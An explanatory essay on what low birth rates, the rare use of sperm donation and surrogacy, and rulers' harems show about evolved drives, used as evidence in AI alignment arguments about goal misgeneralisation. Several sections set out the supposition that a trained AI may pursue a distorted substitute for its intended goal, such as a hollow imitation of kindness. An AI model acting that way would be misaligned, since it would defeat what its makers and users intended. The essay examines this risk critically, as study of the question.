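# Low fertility in affluent societies as evidence about how evolved drives behave when people gain power

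## Why do birth rates come up in arguments about AI?

Women in most rich countries now have fewer than two children on average, and in a few of these countries they have fewer than one. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants. People in rich countries can feed and house more children than nearly any of their ancestors could, yet most stop at one or two. Economists have tried since the 1960s to explain why births tend to fall as incomes rise, and Claudia Goldin's *The Downside of Fertility* (2025) reviews their attempts.

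Engineers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to improve a score. Nobody knows for certain what a very capable system would do with the motives this process leaves in it. Humans are a capable species produced by a somewhat similar process, natural selection, so writers on AI use human birth rates as a rough measure of how closely our behaviour still follows what that process favoured.

### Birth rates today

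Demographers usually measure births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and, at each age, had children at the rate recorded for women of that age in a single year. To calculate it, they add up the yearly births per woman in the seven five-year age groups from 15–19 to 45–49, then multiply by five because a woman spends five years in each group. Our World in Data (2026) calculates its continental figures this way in *Fertility rate*.

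South Korea's 2025 figures show how birth rates at different ages add up to a national fertility rate. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) reports 21.2 births per 1,000 women aged 25–29, 73.1 per 1,000 aged 30–34 and 52.1 per 1,000 aged 35–39. These rates add up to 146.4 per 1,000. Each age group spans five years, so multiplying by five gives 732 births per 1,000 women, or 0.73 children per woman. Younger and older women account for the other 0.07 of the national rate of 0.80.

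The total fertility rate is based on a single year's births, but women have children over many years, so the rate can mislead when people change the age at which they have them. If many women put off a first child from 28 to 35, the rate drops while they wait and recovers when they catch up, even if each has as many children as before. Something similar is happening in South Korea, where the birth rate for women aged 25–29 fell by almost a third between 2020 and 2025 while the rate for those aged 35–39 rose by almost a quarter. Completed fertility, the number of children that people born in a given year had by the end of their reproductive lives, avoids this problem, but demographers have to wait decades to measure it.

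The replacement level is the fertility rate at which each generation replaces itself, leaving migration aside. In rich countries it is about 2.1 children per woman. The extra 0.1 makes up for girls who die before they can have children and for the slight surplus of boys at birth. Where more children die, the replacement level is higher. White American women around 1870 had a total fertility rate of 4.55, but by Goldin's figures only 3.41 of those children would have lived to the age of five.

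Of the 38 members of the OECD, which are mostly rich countries, only Israel had a fertility rate above 2.1 in 2023, and Goldin counts 23 below 1.5. Israel's rate has stayed near three for thirty years, which she attributes largely to the ultra-Orthodox. Japan's rate fell to a record low of 1.14 in 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Japan 2025 Births Hit Record Low of 671,000*. Singapore's fell to 0.87 in the same year, and its government has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The United States birth rate is the lowest on record, and would be lower still if women over 30 were not having more children, according to NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026). South Korea is the only country in this group whose rate has recently risen. It reached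 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, and The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September* (2026) gives 0.9 as the likely figure for the whole year, which would be the highest since 2019.

The United Nations estimates 2.23 children per woman worldwide in 2026. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick correct that estimate for recent birth registrations and get 2.19 at most. They put the world's replacement level at about 2.20, higher than the rich-country figure because more children die in poor countries. On their numbers, humanity has just dropped below replacement for the first time. They concede that the gap is within measurement error, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, and the UN's central projection puts the drop about two decades away.

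According to the abstract printed in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the recent fall in fertility has been steepest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. Thailand's fertility rate in 2025 was 0.87, the same as Singapore's. Low fertility is therefore no longer limited to the affluent, and anyone who uses it as evidence about what power does to human drives has to account for people with little power who also have few children.

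### Selection and the drives it left behind

Through natural selection, gene variants that lead their carriers to leave more surviving offspring than their neighbours become more common in the next generation. Over many generations, traits that helped ancestors reproduce spread through the population. The process has no mind or plan, but it has what writers on AI call an outer objective, the quantity that a shaping process selects or trains for. For natural selection, that quantity is some measure of genetic fitness.

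The usual candidate is inclusive fitness: an individual's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through relatives. A full sister has a relatedness of one half, because any variant that differs between people has a 50% chance of being in her too if it is in her sibling. A child also counts for one half, a niece for one quarter. Someone who gives up one child of their own, and thereby enables a sister to raise three more than she otherwise would, loses a half and gains three quarters. (Biologists and philosophers disagree about which measure is the right one, and on some of them a species of eight billion looks like a triumph.)

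This process doesn't require an animal to know about fitness. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), an essay that many later versions of the argument draw on. Sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, which gets the animal through the winter so that it can mate in spring. No animal brain could work through that chain, but a brain that finds apples delicious only has to learn where the apples are. Animals therefore evolved rewards for events that their own behaviour could bring about in the short run and that reliably went along with reproduction in the long run.

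A reward of this kind produces a learned drive, a motive that the shaping process built in because it used to serve the outer objective. Sexual desire, status-seeking and love of children are examples. The word "learned" comes from the comparison with AI training, but these instincts were "learned" across generations rather than in any one person's lifetime.

On Yudkowsky's account, general reasoning evolved late, and people used it to get more of what they already wanted, such as sugar and sex. A fitness maximizer, an agent that chooses whatever it expects to spread its genes most, would not want sex with contraception and would lose interest in sweets as soon as they became unhealthy. In Yudkowsky's grimmest example, women past menopause would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves on becoming a net drain on the family's resources. He thinks such a creature is possible in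 principle. Evolution didn't produce one because it modifies existing brains in small steps and can't redesign them from scratch, and because nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. It produced many separate desires instead, which he calls "a thousand shards of desire".

This is an essayist's reconstruction, and he offers no experiment to support it. But its central distinction, between acting on evolved drives and maximizing fitness, is standard in evolutionary psychology, where researchers have insisted on it since the late 1980s.

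### Gradient descent, and why people compare it with selection

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on a task. A computer runs the network on some examples and works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Then it changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. This procedure is called gradient descent, and its outer objective is a low loss.

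Writers on AI compare natural selection with the training of neural networks because both act on results. Genes spread if their carriers reproduce, whatever the carriers intend, and patterns of weights persist if they score well, however the network produces the score. Neither process has to produce an organism or network that represents the outer objective, and neither is guaranteed to.

The comparison between natural selection and gradient descent is loose. Gradient descent calculates which way to adjust the network and does so directly, whereas selection changes genomes, which then grow brains that do their own learning. Engineers can also alter the loss partway through training if they dislike the results. Yudkowsky's essay discusses only animals and people, and its comparison is with reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries things and repeats whatever brought a reward.

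### The argument in steps

The argument from birth rates to AI runs as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped human beings for genetic fitness and for nothing else.
2. Human beings now understand what genetic fitness is, and many of them have the means to raise their own far above the usual level.
3. Almost none of them do so.
4. So a process that selects for one quantity can produce a capable mind that doesn't pursue it, and a trained AI system may likewise not pursue what its makers trained it for.

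Yudkowsky's 2007 essay makes the claims about humans, and *A lot of people want kids* explicitly extends the argument to AI. The latter is one of the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The page's evidence that people are indifferent to fitness is mostly everyday observation. People compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for the chance to donate to a sperm or egg bank, and the banks have to pay their donors. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children.

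Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, preventing every illness and lengthening life without changing the child's personality. They expect that many parents would be delighted, and that the treatment would eventually become universal if it proved safe and cheap. If so, parents want children and families rather than the survival of their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a few people may really care about their genes, but suspect that some of those people mostly enjoy beating the competition.

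They may well be right about the parents, but nobody can run the test, and the result would show less than it seems to. People who don't care about DNA as such can still care intensely about having children, and until very recently that was enough to spread their DNA. Their surroundings have since changed. Misgeneralization occurs when a learned drive that served the outer objective in the conditions that shaped it stops doing so in new ones. The stock example is sexual desire in a world with contraception.

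Low birth rates come up in arguments about AI as evidence that a trained system may end up wanting something other than its training objective. One clear case is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often it does. The human case also differs from AI training because humans acquired the concept of fitness long after they had their drives, while engineers can describe to a language model what they want from it during its training. Experiments on AI systems would have to show how much difference that makes.

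The stronger claim is that the miss would be a catastrophe. If AI systems end up caring about kindness the way people care about genetic fitness, Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to invent a counterpart to birth control, which would satisfy the machine's drive but look to any human like a pointless imitation of kindness. Birth rates give this claim much less support, because people disagree about whether the human miss was a disaster.

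### The opposite lesson

Some people find the same facts reassuring. A long-standing fear about powerful AI is that it will satisfy a goal in the most extreme form available, which is called extreme instantiation or edge instantiation. For example, a machine asked to make people smile might fix their faces into permanent grins, because each step towards more smiling scores well.

Humans who gained power over their surroundings haven't pursued any single drive without limit. A billionaire who likes sweet things doesn't eat them all day. Couples who love children and could afford ten usually have about two, and spend the rest of their money and time on those children and on other things. Most human wants look satiable, meaning that further satisfaction quickly loses value and extra resources go elsewhere. On this reading, people did drift away from the outer objective of reproductive fitness,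 but no single drive took over, and their lives still include music and grandparents. Yudkowsky himself is glad that humans are not fitness maximizers, and asks what such creatures would do with the galaxies except fill them with efficient replicators.

He and Soares would reply that the moderation may not last, because human drives stopped reliably leading to reproduction only recently, and whenever a technology has let people have more of what they like while reproducing less, they have used it. Perhaps the billionaire is moderate because his desires are limited, or perhaps only because his body, his neighbours and the technology of his day restrict him. Birth rates alone can't show which explanation is right. Better evidence comes from people who had unusual power over others, or who could have had more children with almost no sacrifice and didn't.

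The disagreement leaves two questions that the human record might help answer. The first is whether learned drives keep pursuing the outer objective once the people who have them can see it and reach it. The second is how bad the result is when they don't, which depends on whose wishes it is judged by. Natural selection has no wishes, so a couple who stop at two children disappoint nobody, but the makers of an AI system do have wishes and must live with whatever the system does instead.

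## What cheap ways to have more children do people leave unused?

Someone trying to maximize their genetic fitness in a rich country today would have at least five ways to get past the usual two children. They could have more within a marriage, have them with several partners, pay surrogates, donate eggs or donate sperm. Raising a child at home takes a great deal of money and about two decades of attention, whereas a sperm donor spends almost no money or time on a child, and in many countries the sperm bank pays him. The argument that people don't pursue genetic fitness relies on their leaving the cheap routes unused, because a couple who stop at two may find a third child too expensive.

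### More children at home, or with more partners

No rich country limits how many children a couple may have, so the obstacles are the money and effort each child takes. The US Department of Agriculture estimated in 2017 that a middle-income married couple would spend $233,610 raising a child born in 2015 to age 18, not counting university fees. The mother also goes through another pregnancy and often loses earnings. A fitness maximizer would have a third child anyway, since in a rich country it is very unlikely to endanger the first two. But because a third child demands so much, a couple's decision not to have one is weak evidence about what they want.

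A man can also have children with several women, at once or in sequence. Laws against bigamy stop him from marrying them all but not from fathering their children, though he has to pay child support. In Great Britain the standard formula takes 12% of an ordinary earner's gross income for one child living elsewhere, 16% for two and 19% for three or more, so under the formula a fourth or a tenth child adds nothing to his bill. About one American adult in ten has had children with more than one partner, by the Census Bureau's 2014 figures, though in most cases one relationship had probably ended before the next began. The greater difficulty is that he has to find women who will accept the arrangement, and he may lose the partner he has. Rulers who kept harems could ignore this difficulty. A woman gains much less from extra partners because she still carries every pregnancy herself.

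### Surrogates and egg donors

Surrogacy removes that limit. Clinic staff fertilise an egg outside the body (in vitro fertilisation, or IVF), and another woman carries the child. In the United States this usually costs well over $100,000 per birth. British law allows surrogates only reasonable expenses, and few women volunteer. *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), a report by the UK's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, puts the number of surrogates having IVF at 230 to 250 in a typical year. Surrogacy is out of reach for most people, but not for the very rich. At $200,000 a birth, a billion dollars would pay for 5,000 children, not counting the cost of raising them.

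Women can be paid to donate eggs. *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women applying to be donors* (Pacey, Lassen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial egg bank in Florida that paid $5,000 to $5,500 per donation and let a woman donate up to six times. Each donation usually went to one recipient, occasionally to two, so a woman who donated six times could have children in six to twelve families and earn at least $30,000. Donors went through medical and psychological screening, ovarian stimulation and a procedure to collect the eggs.

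Only 61 of the 2,443 applicants, or 2.5%, had eggs frozen for use. About half failed the entry criteria, which included being between 18 and 30 and within a set BMI range. Women who do donate don't have many children this way either. About 1,660 women donated eggs in the UK in 2024, and donor eggs accounted for at most 6% of about 21,400 IVF births, or roughly 1,300 babies, which is less than one per donor.

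### Sperm donation

Sperm donation is a clear example of a cheap way to have more children that few men use. Cryos International, a Danish company that runs the world's largest sperm bank, paid donors €65–70 for each sample that passed its tests in 2018 and 2019. British clinics may pay only reasonable expenses. Donors have to keep attending the clinic and giving blood and urine samples, but they don't have to raise or pay for the resulting children.

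Most European countries limit how many children or families one donor can help create. The caps run from one child in Cyprus to 15 in Germany, and Sweden and Belgium allow six families, according to Euronews (2025). Denmark allows 12 pregnancies, according to B.T.'s *Europæisk organisation anbefaler fælles grænse for børn per donor* (2026). The UK allows ten families, not counting the donor's own, according to the HFEA's *Using donated eggs, sperm or embryos in treatment*. These limits mostly apply only within each country, and no international limit exists. PET's *Sperm donated in UK may be used to make many families worldwide* notes that the British rule doesn't cover sperm sent abroad.

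In July 2026 the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology proposed an EU-wide cap of 50 families per donor, to fall later to 15 or fewer. Even the cap of 50 would be a large reduction, since some banks allow up to 75 families and others set no limit.

Suppose a British man with two children of his own donates sperm, and clinics use it for the full ten families. Two widely used Danish donors each averaged about 1.4 children per family in Belgium. Clinics there used one for 53 children in 38 families, according to The Brussels Times' *Cancer risk passed on to some 197 children by sperm donor*, and the other for 53 children in 39 families, according to The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits*. At that rate, the British man would have 14 children through donation and 16 in total, eight times as many as before.

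The same sum for other limits gives the following, again for a man who already has two children:

| Families allowed per donor | Children by donation | Total children | Compared with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Sweden, Belgium) | 8 | 10 | 5 times |
| 10 (UK) | 14 | 16 | 8 times |
| 15 (proposed eventual EU limit) | 21 | 23 | about 12 times |
| 50 (proposed first EU limit) | 70 | 72 | 36 times |
| 75 (voluntary limit at some banks) | 105 | 107 | about 54 times |

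Some British donors have exceeded the estimate in the second row. In *Breaches of the 10 family limit*, a reply to a freedom of information request, the HFEA, which regulates fertility treatment, confirmed that six anonymous donors had each fathered 20 children by insemination and nine had fathered 21 or more, all without breaking the 10-family limit. The HFEA considers only treatment after April 2006 when it judges breaches, so some of those children may date from before the rule.

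Few men take up the offer. The UK registered 800 new sperm donors in 2024, but clinics had imported the sperm of 57% of them from abroad. Only 300 to 400 British men a year become donors. About 330,000 boys are born in the UK each year, so roughly one man in a thousand becomes a donor.

### How many men could use it?

Writers who doubt the argument often point out that clinics accept only a small fraction of the men who apply to be sperm donors. *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men applying to be sperm donors* (Pacey, Pennings and colleagues, 2023) followed everyone who applied to Cryos in Denmark and the United States over two years. The company got usable samples from 444 of them, or 3.8%.

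The clinic was less selective than that figure suggests. About 55% of the applicants withdrew, missed an appointment, never returned a questionnaire or stopped replying. More than 3,000 filled in the online form and then never responded to the clinic. Cryos turned away about 40% because of health risks, failed tests, poor sperm survival after freezing or failure to meet the entry criteria.

If nobody had dropped out, about 14% of applicants, or one in seven, would have passed every stage, according to a rough estimate from the published counts. The estimate multiplies the pass rates at each stage, counting only men who either passed or failed: 81% for the initial application, 78% for the semen test, 32% for the medical questionnaire, 90% for the medical consultation, 82% for the genetic and infection tests and 92% for the final release tests. It assumes that the men who dropped out were as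 healthy as those who stayed, so it may be too high, because some probably left expecting to fail.

With a stricter semen test, far fewer men could donate sperm. In *Associations of Lifestyle Factors with Cadmium and Nickel in Seminal Fluid*, 119 of 134 potential donors failed the first semen analysis. Using that failure rate instead of the one at Cryos cuts the estimated share of men who could donate to about 2%. So between one man in fifty and one in seven could probably donate, if applicants are typical of men in general.

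Demand for donor sperm limits donation more than donors' health does. The HFEA figures imply about 2,800 births from IVF with donor sperm in 2024, plus 760 from donor insemination, in which staff place sperm directly in the womb, for a total of about 3,500 babies. If each donor fathered 14 children across ten families, 250 donors a year would be enough for the whole country, or fewer than one man in a thousand.

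If every man who could pass the tests became a donor, about 46,000 men from each year's births would share 3,500 babies on the 14% estimate, or about a thirteenth of a child each. On the 2% estimate, each would gain about half a child. Donors already outnumber births by donation in Switzerland, which had 935 registered sperm donors in 2024 and 111 such births, according to Swissinfo's *When sperm crosses borders, national safeguards fall short*. That is about one birth for every eight donors.

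Even unlimited demand would not let all men gain in this way, because each child has one genetic father and natural selection works on shares of the next generation. If every man had ten more children, the average man's share would not change. The eightfold gain in the worked example is possible only because nearly all other men don't do the same.

Men in general could not each have dozens of children by sperm donation, because few places are available. Any one healthy man could still have several more children this way, and if men cared about their genetic share, they should compete fiercely for those places. In a population of fitness maximizers, men would bid for them until sperm banks could charge donors. They would also create demand by offering to pay for women's treatment and the children's upbringing.

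*If Anyone Builds It* emphasizes that sperm banks pay donors. Payment overstates men's reluctance to donate, because part of it is for regular visits and tests, and because banks want a small group of men with unusually good samples. But the statistics still support the book's point. In Britain, where donors receive only expenses, clinics import more than half of their new donors, so British men have left places open that they could have filled. ESHRE also expects longer waits and higher prices if limits per donor tighten and banks can't find more men.

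A man whom clinics reject can still offer his sperm privately, usually online. Willows (2026), in *Risk Assessment*, describes a growing use of informal donation outside clinics. It bypasses medical screening and limits on the number of families per donor, and the donor may become the legal father. Still, a man whose only aim was to have more children would try informal donation.

### The people who do use these routes

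A few do, and these cheap methods can give them hundreds of children. In 2023 a Dutch court barred one man from donating again after evidence that his sperm had produced at least 550 people through several clinics, sperm banks and private arrangements. A donor who donates in several countries can legally have more than 100 children and sometimes more than 1,000, according to the Donor Conception Network's *Why 50 families is still too many* (2026).

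The best-documented recent case is the first of the two Danish donors in the worked example. He started donating to the European Sperm Bank in Copenhagen as a student in 2005 and passed all its medical tests. The bank sold his sperm for 17 years to 67 clinics in 14 countries. At least 197 children resulted, according to *Donor 7069* (2025), an investigation by members of the European Broadcasting Union, and the total may be higher because five countries declined to release figures. Belgian clinics used his sperm for more than six times the permitted number of families. Some of his sperm cells carried a harmful variant of TP53, a gene that normally helps prevent cancer. The bank identified him as the source of the variant in November 2023, and some of the children have died of cancer.

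The second Danish donor, whose case Belgian authorities made public around the start of September 2026, had a probably harmful variant in a gene that strengthens blood vessels and skin. Cryos had sent his sperm to 24 countries. Measured by number of children, both men have had extraordinary evolutionary success, even allowing for the children who inherited the variants. But the banks distributed the sperm, so the number of children doesn't show that either man wanted that many.

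Fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm look more deliberate. DNA tests confirmed in 2019 that Jan Karbaat, who ran a clinic near Rotterdam, had fathered at least 49 of his patients' children. Donald Cline, a doctor in Indianapolis, fathered more than 90 in the same way in the 1970s and 1980s. Cline said he used his own sperm when he had no donor sample available. Whatever his reason, a fertility doctor could father many children this way with little to lose unless he was discovered, and most apparently didn't.

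A few very rich men have also had far more children than usual. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, wrote in 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children in 12 countries. He began donating sperm to help a friend, and he says a clinic then told him that good donors were scarce and that it was his civic duty to donate more. He has six other children with three partners. A Moscow clinic has since advertised IVF with his sperm that is free to patients because he pays for it.

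The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that Xu Bo, a Chinese video game billionaire, had sought dozens of children through American surrogates. His company put the total at a little over 100. Elon Musk, who often warns that low birth rates threaten civilisation, has at least 14 known children with four women.

These men use their money more like a fitness maximizer than almost anyone else does, though Xu reportedly wanted sons to take over his business, which is a different aim from spreading his genes as widely as possible. They are also rare. Reporters have found only a few families this large among the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires. Others may have kept theirs private, but the true number would have to be many times larger for such families to be common.

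### What donors want

Researchers have often asked sperm donors why they donate. The most common reasons are money, curiosity about the quality of their own sperm, and altruism, according to *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor*. The HFEA's *Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020* (2022) concludes that British donors are mostly altruistic, based partly on their tendency to live in areas at least as well off as average. Where donors live is only indirect evidence of their motives, and a man who wanted to spread his genes might not admit it to a researcher.

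Asking donors how many offspring they would accept is more revealing, because a fitness maximizer would want no limit. ESHRE cites a 2020 survey of 233 active sperm donors in Denmark and the United States. Nearly half were comfortable with more than 100 offspring or thought the number didn't matter, while 19% preferred a limit of ten or fewer. In an older Swedish survey, only 2.6% of 88 sperm donors found an unlimited number acceptable. So even among men who chose to donate, many wanted fewer genetic children than they could have had, and many others didn't mind either way.

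Part of men's reluctance to donate sperm comes from what may happen later. A donor can no longer count on staying anonymous, because cheap DNA tests let his offspring find him, and under British law children conceived from sperm donated since 2005 can learn his name at 18. Responding to dozens of strangers who want to know him could take up much of his life, and he may worry about the effect on the children he is raising. These are real drawbacks for the man, but they would hardly matter to an agent that cared only about spreading its genes.

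### Raising children and passing on genes

The natural reply is that parents want to bring children up. They want to know them, teach them a language and perhaps a religion, and pass on a way of life they think is good. A sperm donor does none of this. He has to trust strangers with the upbringing and may never learn how it went. On this view, it's unsurprising that men ignore sperm banks, and it doesn't mean they care little about children.

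The behaviour of people who receive donations supports the reply. Heterosexual couples accounted for 44% of British IVF cycles with donor sperm between 2016 and 2020, and in most of those couples a man was planning to raise a child who would carry another man's genes. Many of these couples pay for the treatment themselves, because the National Health Service funded only about 15% of IVF treatments with donor sperm, compared with 40% of those using the patient's own eggs and a partner's sperm. Some men therefore pay to raise a child who won't carry their genes, while others turn down money for donating sperm, which would pass on their genes without giving them a child to raise.

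Genes do matter to parents, though. In the 1990s clinics began injecting a single sperm into an egg, which allowed many men with fertility problems to use their own sperm. British births from donor sperm fell from almost 2,400 in 1994 to about 900 in 2006, and the HFEA attributes the fall to this technique. Given the choice, many of these couples preferred a child related to both of them. This counts against the strongest version of the claim in *If Anyone Builds It*, that most people don't care about genetic fitness at all. It fits better with the narrower claim that people want to raise children, prefer those children to be genetically their own, and have little interest in genetic children they will never meet.

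Sperm banks let men pass on their genes without raising the children, but most men act on their love of children and ignore this chance. The reply therefore explains why people don't use the cheapest way to have more children. Even so, they aren't maximizing their fitness.

It also applies only to donation. A billionaire could hire enough staff to raise ten or twenty children himself and teach them whatever he liked.

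## Did rulers with great power try to have as many children as possible?

Before sperm banks, a man could have hundreds of children only if he controlled a great many women, as some rulers did. A king who could kill his rivals and confine women in a palace faced few of the restraints that law and public opinion place on a modern billionaire, so the king's behaviour is better evidence of what people do when almost nobody can stop them. A queen could not have hundreds of children, however powerful she was, because she had to carry each one herself. Maria Theresa of Austria had 16 children, and Elizabeth I of England had none.

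### Betzig's comparison of societies

The anthropologist Laura Betzig made the best-known case that rulers used their power to have many children. For *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986), she read other scholars' accounts of how people settled disputes in more than a hundred societies to find out whether the stronger party simply won. A man who kills a neighbour in a small foraging band risks revenge from the victim's relatives, while a despot can kill a subject with impunity.

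Betzig had already set out the test in a 1982 article, which compared conflict asymmetry (how far the outcome of a dispute depends on who is more powerful), hierarchy, and the degree of polygyny (how many wives or concubines men had). The three were correlated, and powerful men kept the most women where they could harm others with impunity. In 1990 she published her codes for despotism and for harems, so other researchers can check her judgements for each society.

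This test's weakness is that it counts women rather than births, and men may want several wives for reasons other than children. *Causes of Polygyny* (White and Burton, 1988) compared rival explanations across 142 societies from the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, which anthropologists designed to avoid counting neighbouring peoples with a shared history as separate evidence. It linked polygyny to close-knit groups of related men and to wars in which men captured women. A chief with ten wives might also gain farm labour and ten sets of in-laws.

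In her later paper *Means, variances, and ranges in reproductive success* (2012), Betzig counts children directly. She reports that the most prolific men had 15 or 16 children among hunter-gatherers and 80 or 85 among people who herded animals and kept gardens. Emperors in the first agricultural civilisations, from Mesopotamia to Peru, had hundreds. The figures for women did not show a similar rise.

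The highest number of children depends on one man, though, and a larger population has more chances to produce an extreme case. An empire of millions would probably hold a higher record than a few hundred foragers even if power had the same effect in both. Among ordinary men in non-industrial societies, those with higher status do tend to have more children, but the link seems about as strong among foragers as among farmers. Still, emperors on different continents, with no contact between them, all built harems and had hundreds of children. That is good evidence that men's evolved drives still produced many descendants when their power grew, at least before modern contraception, but it doesn't show whether the emperors wanted the descendants or only the women.

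### Moulay Ismail of Morocco

The usual textbook example is Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727 and is credited with 888 children. In *The Case of Moulay Ismael*, Oberzaucher and Grammer (2014) went back to the account of Dominique Busnot, a French envoy who visited in 1704. Busnot wrote that the emperor, then 57, had 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines, and that midwives smothered the concubines' daughters at birth but let the wives' daughters live. Including the girls, that comes to about 1,171 births in 32 years, or one every ten days.

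An earlier critic, Einon, had argued that one man could not father so many children, partly because a woman can conceive only about an eighth of the time. Oberzaucher and Grammer tested this claim with a computer simulation. They gave the emperor 504 women, each starting at a random point in her menstrual cycle, and varied the chance of conception by cycle day. A woman who became pregnant left the pool for 18 months. They then added constraints, such as five days without sex during menstruation, miscarriages, infant deaths and sperm that grew less potent as he aged. In some runs he was somewhat more drawn to women who were ovulating.

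The results depend heavily on how likely a woman is to conceive on a given day, so Oberzaucher and Grammer ran the simulation with three published sets of estimates. Two of these, Wilcox–Weinberg and Barrett–Marshall, come from couples whom researchers followed over time. The third, by Jöchle, comes from German soldiers' wives who saw their husbands briefly during the world wars, and from conceptions after rape. Jöchle suspected that infrequent sex or strong emotion could trigger ovulation. Oberzaucher and Grammer think his figures suit concubines who seldom saw the emperor, but they are the most speculative of the three.

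| Conception estimates | Times a day he needed to have sex to reach 1,171 children | Children if he had sex once a day | Harem size beyond which more women added no children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcox–Weinberg | 1.43 | 356 to 805 | about 70 |
| Barrett–Marshall | 1.63 | 309 to 713 | about 65 |
| Jöchle | 0.83 | 654 to 1,387 | about 110 |

The ranges in the third column cover the different combinations of constraints. Sex once a day would have been enough only on Jöchle's figures. On the other two sets of figures, the emperor would have needed to have sex about three times every two days for 32 years, including when he was ill or at war. Oberzaucher and Grammer conclude only that the reports could be true.

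The reports conflict. *The offspring sex ratio at birth* (Saadat, 2024) gives the Guinness World Records figures of 525 sons and 342 daughters by 1703, which also go back to Busnot. Four wives could not have had 342 daughters, so either the midwives spared many of the concubines' girls or the count is wrong. Busnot was also a Christian envoy describing a Muslim ruler who held Christian captives, so he had some reason to emphasize cruelty.

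Court records have the opposite bias, towards overcounting. Saadat studied Fath-Ali Shah, who ruled Persia from 1797 to 1834. Two court historians credited him with 260 children, of whom 159 died before he did. One of his sons wrote that nobody since Adam had had so many. When a king's family boasts like this, every extra child adds to his prestige, so his chroniclers have little reason to round down. Rumours can exaggerate even more. Popular stories credited Augustus the Strong, an eighteenth-century ruler of Saxony and Poland, with more than 350 children, but he acknowledged nine.

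### Genghis Khan and the Y chromosome

DNA seemed to offer evidence that didn't depend on unreliable chroniclers. The Y chromosome passes from father to son almost unchanged, and small copying errors build up at a roughly steady rate. Geneticists can count the differences between two men's Y chromosomes to estimate how long ago they shared an ancestor in the male line.

In *The Genetic Legacy of the Mongols*, Zerjal, Xue and colleagues (2003) examined the Y chromosomes of 2,123 Asian men. Most men had a unique pattern, but about 8% of men in a region from the Pacific to the Caspian Sea, spread over 16 populations, had almost the same one, which the team called the star cluster. They estimated that its carriers shared a male-line ancestor who lived about 1,000 years ago, probably in Mongolia, where the cluster was most varied. If the sample was representative, about 16 million men carried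 it, or one man in 200 worldwide.

The lineage could have spread so fast only if its share of the population grew by about 36% per generation for 34 generations. Zerjal and colleagues calculated that chance could not explain this. The Y chromosome has few genes, so a biological advantage was unlikely too. They proposed that Genghis Khan (about 1162–1227) and his male relatives spread the lineage by having many children and killing other men, and that his descendants continued to do so as rulers. The lineage's range roughly matched the borders of his empire. The main exception was the Hazaras of Pakistan, many of whom say they descend from him.

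Nobody had Genghis Khan's DNA, however, and later, larger studies weakened the case. Wei, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Whole-sequence analysis indicates that the Y chromosome C2\*-Star Cluster traces back to ...*, used data on 18,210 people from 292 populations and dated the common ancestor to about 2,600 years ago, some seventeen centuries before Genghis Khan was born. He may still have carried the lineage, but so would many ordinary Mongols who were not his descendants, and their migrations could have spread it. The Kerey, a Kazakh tribe, have the highest known share of carriers, at 76.5%, and *Inferring human history in East Asia from Y chromosomes* (2013) calls it unlikely that they got it from him.

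In 2026 a team led by Ayken Askapuli published DNA from medieval tombs in Kazakhstan, in the part of the empire that Genghis Khan's eldest son Jochi and his heirs had ruled. *Genomes from tombs of the Golden Horde*, by the anthropologist and co-author John Hawks, reports that all three men in the study belonged to the star cluster, but none was Jochi, and one had lived in the 1700s. Their branch of the cluster is much rarer among men today than the main one, according to UW–Madison's *DNA analysis provides insight into Mongol Empire's genetics*. *Molecular Genealogy of a Mongol Queen's Family* draws on other elite graves to raise the possibility that Genghis Khan carried a different lineage, R1b-M343, which is mostly found in western Eurasia. His tomb has not been found, so his lineage remains uncertain.

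Even if the original attribution to Genghis Khan had held up, it would be weak evidence about what he wanted. Growth of 36% per generation doesn't require any man to have hundreds of children. Men in the ruling families only had to raise somewhat more sons than other men did, for centuries. A dynasty that holds on to land and kills its rivals can do that even if none of its members care how many descendants they will have.

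### Rulers who had few children

*If Anyone Builds It* gives no examples to support its claim that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. The claim is unlikely to be wrong, but thousands is a very high threshold. Even on the most generous estimates in the simulation, an emperor who had sex every day for 32 years would have had about 1,400 children. Before artificial insemination, no ruler could have had many thousands, even if he wanted them.

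Many rulers with enormous power had far fewer than the few hundred children that were possible. Augustus, the first Roman emperor, had one child, a daughter. Trajan and Hadrian had none that historians know of, and each left the empire to an adopted heir. The popes governed much of central Italy for over a thousand years under a rule of celibacy, which some of them broke. In the twentieth century, artificial insemination removed the physical limit on how many children a man could have, and Soviet farms were using it on a large scale for sheep and cattle by the late 1930s. Stalin had three acknowledged children. No dictator is known to have used the technique to have thousands, which supports the book's claim much better than anything from the age of harems.

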